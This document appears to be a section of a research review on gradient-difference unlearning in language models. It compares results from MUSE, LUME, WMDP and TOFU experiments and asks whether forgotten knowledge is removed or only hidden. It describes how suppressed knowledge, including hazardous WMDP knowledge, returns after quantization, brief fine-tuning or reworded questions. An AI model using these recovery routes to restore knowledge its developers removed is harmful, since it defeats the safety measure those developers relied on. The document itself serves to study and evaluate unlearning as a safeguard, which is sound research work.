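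An attacker could identify the news articles almost perfectly both before and after GradDiff. The retrained model's A was 0.47, so GradDiff's leakage score of 108.1 corresponds to an A of about 0.98. Before unlearning, the articles were identifiable because the model gave their text unusually high probability, and GradDiff lowered that probability so far that it became unusually low, which also identified them.

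Ascent alone came close to passing the same test, with a score of 5.2, even though it destroyed the model. A model that fails on all text fails equally on forgotten and unseen articles, so the attacker can't tell them apart. On the books, GradDiff's negative score suggests too little forgetting, but the ruined model from ascent alone scored almost the same, so part of GradDiff's score may come from differences between the books and the unseen text rather than from remaining memory.

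The stopping rule probably made GradDiff's utility look worse. MUSE stops a run after the first epoch in which utility is below the retrained model's, or after ten epochs if that never happens. The original model started only 0.2 points above that level on the news articles and 7.6 points below it on the books, so the books run would have ended after one epoch unless that epoch raised utility by at least 7.6 points. So GradDiff had little chance to reach the recovery that Maini and colleagues saw.

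In *LUME*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on short stories, invented biographies containing personal details such as phone numbers, and real Wikipedia biographies. They then had it forget about half of each, letting every run continue for ten epochs. With GradDiff, scores on both the forget set and the retain set fell quickly, but here too the retain scores later began to rise again.

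During the longer run, privacy first improved and then worsened. A membership inference attack started with perfect success, fell to chance as training went on, and dropped below chance after the seventh epoch, a sign of over-unlearning. The model also lost accuracy on MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects. It lost less than with ascent alone or KL minimisation, but more than with NPO, though NPO left the biographies it was meant to forget easy to identify.

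Large or repeated unlearning requests do more damage to the rest of the model. In the *MUSE* tests, utility fell as the news forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. It also tended to fall when the developer split the larger set into four requests and handled them in turn.

### How much is due to poor tuning?

MUSE and LUME both used TOFU's learning rate and batch size, so Gradient Difference may have done worse in them than it would with tuned settings. TOFU also reports trying a learning rate ten times smaller, which barely changed the model's weights, but it doesn't report trying any retain weight other than 1.

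In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) searched for better settings for making Llama-3 8B forget hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. They tested this knowledge with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, on which random guessing scores 25 per cent. They compared GradDiff with ascent alone and with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set text.

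| Method | WMDP accuracy (%, lower is better) | MMLU accuracy (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 58 | 62 | 5.54 |
| Ascent alone | 46 | 50 | infinite |
| GradDiff | 26 | 52 | 4.48 |
| RMU | 29 | 57 | 5.56 |

GradDiff brought hazardous knowledge almost down to chance, while gradient ascent alone did as much general damage and caused far less forgetting. Kolbeinsson and colleagues attribute GradDiff's result to a higher retain weight, but their text gives that weight as 400, while their table of settings gives 40, chosen from a search that went no higher than 100. Both are far above TOFU's weight of 1. The selected learning rate in the table is also not among the rates it lists as searched.

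A high retain weight does not always work. Even a weight of 9 often prevented forgetting in Bu and colleagues' tests on TOFU, where the forgotten and retained authors are very similar. Kolbeinsson and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, which has less in common with the hazardous science to be forgotten. That probably made it easier to protect general knowledge without also preserving the hazardous knowledge.

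Their results also show that the retain term can make a model better at the text it trains on while other abilities decline. GradDiff improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on the collection of Wikipedia articles that supplied the retain set, but the same model lost ten points on MMLU.

Some of the damage also didn't show up in MMLU scores. Kolbeinsson and colleagues combined unlearning with knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model. When they made the edits by fine-tuning, the success score with GradDiff was either 0.99 or 0.32, depending on whether unlearning or editing came first. With RMU, it was at least 0.96 in either order for all three editing methods they tried.

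Tuning also seems to work well when the material to forget is clearly separate from the material to keep. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on English and Korean and had it forget Korean. They tried a range of settings for GradDiff and two other methods, and kept those that best combined poor performance on the forget data with good performance on the retain data. They report that the methods suppressed the unwanted ability almost perfectly, using labels for less than 0.01 per cent of the original training data.

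Dorna and colleagues tuned eight methods on TOFU's largest forgetting task, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. They allotted 27 trials to each method, although the five learning rates and four retain weights (from 1 to 10) they list for GradDiff make only 20 combinations. Their forgetting score combines four measures of remaining knowledge. Their privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks on the unlearned model match those on the retrained model. Higher is better for every score, and the overall scores are harmonic means.

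| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

GradDiff ranks last of the eight methods when the score includes privacy and first when it doesn't. The ranking without privacy is hard to defend, because it puts GradDiff far above the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to match. (The 0.47 comes from applying the formula to the retrained model's scores; the published table repeats 0.58.) The retrained model's forgetting score is only 0.31 because a model can guess parts of many answers without having seen them. GradDiff's 0.97 therefore means it did far worse on the forgotten authors than a model that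 never trained on them.

Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, since a developer would not have a retrained model to measure privacy against. Tuning this way favors over-unlearning, and a gentler setting of GradDiff might have scored better on privacy. But SimNPO was tuned the same way and reached 0.63, so the tuning can't fully explain GradDiff's score.

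The exact privacy score also deserves some caution, because a very poor result on just one of the four attacks could produce it. Dorna and colleagues found that membership inference was one of their less stable measures, and that compressing a model's weights could change the result.

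## Does it remove knowledge or only hide it?

Most tests of forgetting measure only a model's outputs. A model that no longer answers questions about the forget set may have lost the knowledge, or its weights may still contain it without the outputs showing it. In a relearning test, researchers briefly train both the unlearned model and the retrained model, which never had the knowledge, and compare their progress. If the unlearned model regains the knowledge faster than the retrained model learns it, the unlearned model must have kept something.

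Golatkar and colleagues concluded that a baseline they called Negative Gradient removed very little information from the weights. They described the baseline in two ways, one matching GradDiff and the other ascent alone, so it is unclear which they tested. They trained unlearned models on the forgotten images again and counted the epochs until the loss reached a fixed threshold, and the Negative Gradient models reached it very quickly. Error rates did not always reveal the remaining information. When a classifier of ten celebrities' faces had to forget one of them, the baseline got every picture of that person wrong, made no errors on the retain set and had a test error of 18.4 per cent, exactly like the retrained model.

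### Recovering facts without reteaching them

This kind of test is harder to interpret for a large language model. Training on the forgotten facts teaches them again, and if the model learned them in pretraining, its initial training on a huge collection of text, nobody has a version retrained without them for comparison. Deeb and Roger (2024) get around this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

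They count a fact as removed if the final weights don't depend on it. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a method that removes this fact should have produced weights that are not predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the final weights and the answer, which measures how much knowing one helps predict the other, should be zero.

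Their test approximates this in four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows but that nobody could work out from one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts, 628 questions in all.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other 157.

Deeb and Roger applied GradDiff to Llama 3 8B and adjusted the retain weight to lower accuracy on the forget set as much as possible. In the main results, they allowed accuracy on the retain set to fall by at most 5 per cent of its original value. They trained the model to forget facts written as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a model that had only stopped completing certain sentences would not appear to have forgotten the facts.

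Three of the datasets contained facts from pretraining: dates of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and questions about hazardous knowledge from WMDP with near-duplicates removed. GradDiff lowered accuracy on all three, and retraining brought most of it back. The recovery rate, defined as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining, was at least 88 per cent. RMU and training on incorrect answers did no better.

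The recovery rate doesn't account for guessing, so it somewhat overstates the recovery. With four options per question, if accuracy was originally 60 per cent and returns to 53 per cent, the recovery rate is 88 per cent, but only about 80 per cent of the accuracy above chance has returned. Even after correcting for guessing, most of the knowledge was still there.

The design separates recovery from new learning because the retraining facts contain no information about the test facts. Retraining may also teach the model how to handle the questions, but the unlearned model's score is divided by that of the original model, which gets the same practice. Deeb and Roger checked whether the facts were independent on a fourth dataset, of invented people with random birth years. A model that had never seen any of these birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent after retraining on four-fifths of them,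 not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They could not run this check on the pretraining facts because Llama 3 had already seen them.

GradDiff's best result also came from the birthdays, when Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on them before unlearning them. The recovery rate was below 35 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, that is close to the score of a model that never saw them. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Models also learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so success on TOFU may overstate how well GradDiff removes what a model learned in pretraining.

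This result comes from a single dataset and depended on how that dataset was built. In an earlier version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information. The result changed when Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates.

Deeb and Roger also tested whether retraining could expose birthdays that were certainly still in the weights. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied GradDiff only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent on the forget set and was 82 per cent on other birthdays in the retain set. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83 per cent. Because retraining could recover hidden birthdays here, its failure to do so in the ordinary experiment is some evidence of removal. However, they warn that their test could miss facts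 that a method hides separately in different parts of the network.

### Relearning a skill

A skill such as reading Korean doesn't divide into independent facts, so Lee and colleagues compared unlearned models with retrained ones. This was practical because their models were small, with 100 million parameters for English and Korean, and 300 million for arithmetic. The arithmetic model had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

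GradDiff raised the loss on Korean text from 3.5 to 35, while the loss on English rose only from 4.9 to 5.1. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a loss of about 12.5, so the model had become far worse at Korean than random guessing. Lee and colleagues then trained the model on Korean for up to 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and judging it by the fastest recovery. It quickly regained Korean, and the arithmetic model quickly regained multiplication and division.

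They also used distillation, training a student model with the same architecture but random initial weights to reproduce the GradDiff model's token probabilities on the original training data. The student behaved much like its teacher but relearned the forgotten skill substantially more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained model. Since the student and teacher had similar outputs, the teacher's faster relearning must have come from something in its weights.

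Distillation used as many training steps as the original training, so it offers no obvious saving in compute over retraining from scratch. It does save labelling, because GradDiff needs only a small labelled sample, whereas retraining requires someone to find and remove every unwanted example. Lee and colleagues also developed a version in which the student starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. This version used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute of retraining, but that figure comes from a method that trains towards uniform predictions on the forget set, not from GradDiff.

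Better tuning of GradDiff might not solve the problem. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the original model on the retrained model's outputs, for both the forget and retain sets, until the two models' outputs were almost identical. But the original model trained this way still relearned the forgotten skill much faster than the retrained model did. A randomly initialized model trained on the same outputs relearned it at about the retrained model's speed.

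### Could fast relearning be general ability?

Large models learn new material quickly, so relearning forgotten knowledge quickly doesn't prove that any of it survived. Deeb and Roger address much of this objection by using independent facts, and Lee and colleagues do so by comparing against retrained models. Quantization provides better evidence because it can bring knowledge back without any training on the forgotten material.

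Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied GradDiff to the MUSE tasks, then rounded the resulting weights to 4 bits. Their GradDiff models kept more utility than those in the original MUSE tests.

| Task and model | Copying | Knowledge of forget set | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
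| News, GradDiff | 0.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| News, GradDiff, 4-bit | 25.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| News, original, 4-bit | 34.2 | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| News, retrained, 4-bit | 18.5 | 36.0 | 46.5 |
| Books, GradDiff | 0.0 | 2.9 | 44.2 |
| Books, GradDiff, 4-bit | 17.9 | 33.7 | 51.9 |
| Books, original, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Books, retrained, 4-bit | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |

The fairest comparison is between models quantized the same way. In that comparison, the GradDiff model's knowledge of the forget set was about three-quarters of the way from the retrained model's level to the original model's on both tasks. Rounding the weights can't supply the contents of a news article, so the information must have been in them already.

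Quantization restored less of the word-for-word copying. On the books, the quantized GradDiff model scored 17.9, close to the retrained model's 13.6 and far below the original's 85.3. GradDiff may have damaged the model's memory of exact wording more than its memory of facts, or quantization may be a poor way to restore exact wording.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits, the allowed values are 25 apart, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. If unlearning has moved a weight from 3 to 5, rounding erases the change. Most of the unlearned model's weights then round to the same values as the original model's, and the knowledge returns. With 8 bits, the allowed values are about 1.6 apart, and the GradDiff models' scores hardly changed.

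Recovery after training on loosely related text also suggests that knowledge remains in the weights. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that training an unlearned model on general encyclopedia text about Harry Potter could make it reproduce memorised text word for word. They conclude that current approximate methods suppress outputs, but this claim is about the methods as a group, not GradDiff in particular. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such recovery more to similar sentence structure than to a shared topic. If so, training on text with no related facts could also cause recovery.

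### Does stronger unlearning remove more?

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning had stopped too early in these experiments because the model had to stay useful. They allowed larger losses on the retain set, and retraining often recovered the pretraining facts even when they dropped the retain term altogether.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used GradDiff at several strengths to make Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, forget scientific abstracts and computer code in a series of separate requests. They then briefly trained it on all the forgotten data. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set.

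| Learning rate | Requests | Forget accuracy, unlearned (%) | Forget accuracy, relearned (%) | Retain accuracy, unlearned (%) | Retain accuracy, relearned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 100 | 78.8 | 81.8 | 65.5 | 65.5 |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 3.6 | 81.2 | 3.1 | 65.1 |
| 0.00003 | 100 | 9.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 77.0 | 61.6 | 64.0 | 54.4 |

At the lowest learning rate, the model forgot almost nothing. At a rate of 0.000005, it seemed to lose everything, but relearning restored it all. With 100 requests, the loss became permanent only at the highest rate, which also destroyed performance on the retain set. With six requests at that rate, unlearning had little effect and relearning did more damage.

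By Deeb and Roger's standard, the return of forget accuracy is weak evidence that the knowledge was only hidden, because the model saw the forgotten data again. The retain accuracy is stronger evidence, because it rose from 3.1 to 65.1 per cent even though the relearning data came only from the forget set. Brief training on the forgotten documents could hardly have taught the model everything it needed for the retain set, so most of that ability must have survived unlearning.

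GradDiff gave a more promising result when Xu and colleagues combined it with WAGLE, a method that selects influential weights and updates only those. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 27.8 per cent and recovered only to 31.5 per cent after training on unrelated text. Retain accuracy fell by 14 points, to 51.4 per cent, and recovered to 53.5 per cent. But this was an easier test, since the relearning data included none of the forgotten material. In their main experiments, without WAGLE, training on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

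Zhang and colleagues also tried stronger updates, raising GradDiff's learning rate but changing only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. After 4-bit rounding, the model scored 4.8 on knowledge of the Harry Potter books, compared with 33.7 for ordinary GradDiff, so the stronger updates prevented this form of recovery. However, they also badly damaged other knowledge. The model's score on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, fell to zero, and its full-precision score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2.

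### When suppression may be enough

Users who can only send questions to a model can't retrain it or round its weights, so the developer might only need to stop the model from revealing the knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removal. But they caution that a developer can't try every prompt that might get around the suppression, so tests tend to overestimate how well the suppression works.

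Xu and colleagues found that once a model's performance had collapsed on both the forget and retain sets, adversarial prompts, quantization and five examples from the forget set all failed to restore the knowledge. Relearning could still restore it in some cases, which supports the view that the knowledge was only hidden, but a model that performs so poorly on both sets has no practical use.

Suppression can also fail without an attacker. Developers routinely quantize models to make them cheaper to run, and they fine-tune them for new purposes. Either change can bring the suppressed knowledge back, so a developer who relies on suppression has to test the model again after each one. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can make these changes.

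Changing the form of a question can also expose hidden knowledge. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model that has truly unlearned a fact should be as uncertain about it as a model that never saw it. The researchers define obfuscation as burying the fact under false or irrelevant information, and they test for it with yes-no and multiple-choice questions. Their experiments don't include GradDiff, but the same standard shows how over-unlearning can reveal an answer. On a question with five options, a model with no knowledge would give each a probability of 0.2, for an entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of ln 5, or 1.61. If unlearning drives the correct option's probability to zero and leaves the others equal, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, and anyone who sees the probabilities can identify the correct answer from its zero probability.

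### What happens inside the model

Researchers know more about whether the knowledge survives than about how GradDiff hides it. The quantization results suggest that GradDiff models that remain useful stay close to the original weights. Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen layers shows that GradDiff can suppress facts by changing only later layers, but they designed the model so that no other outcome was possible.

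Xu and colleagues examined internal activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output, mostly for gradient ascent alone. They measured the average distance from the original model's activations across layers. At a learning rate of 0.000005, the distance on forget-set text was about 12 after 100 requests and 1.4 after relearning. At 0.00003, it was 133 after the requests and 105 after relearning. The activations stayed much closer to the original when the knowledge was recoverable, but this doesn't show which parts of the network stored the knowledge or blocked access to it.

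*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, which draws on hundreds of small experiments with many methods, conjectures that unlearning damages general mechanisms rather than the particular fact. When the researchers made a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, it also unlearned that Rome is the capital of Italy, about 75 per cent as strongly. They suggest that unlearning had mostly disrupted how the model processes the word "capital" in that context. If so, training on any other capital city could repair the damage and restore the fact about Paris.

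They also conjecture that unlearning soon disconnects the unwanted knowledge from the output, so gradients no longer reach the weights that store it and further ascent can't erase it. This would explain why the model quickly relearned Korean even after GradDiff had driven its loss on the language to 35. In support, they found that repeatedly restoring the hidden ability during unlearning, so that gradients could reach it again, consistently made the ability harder to recover afterwards.
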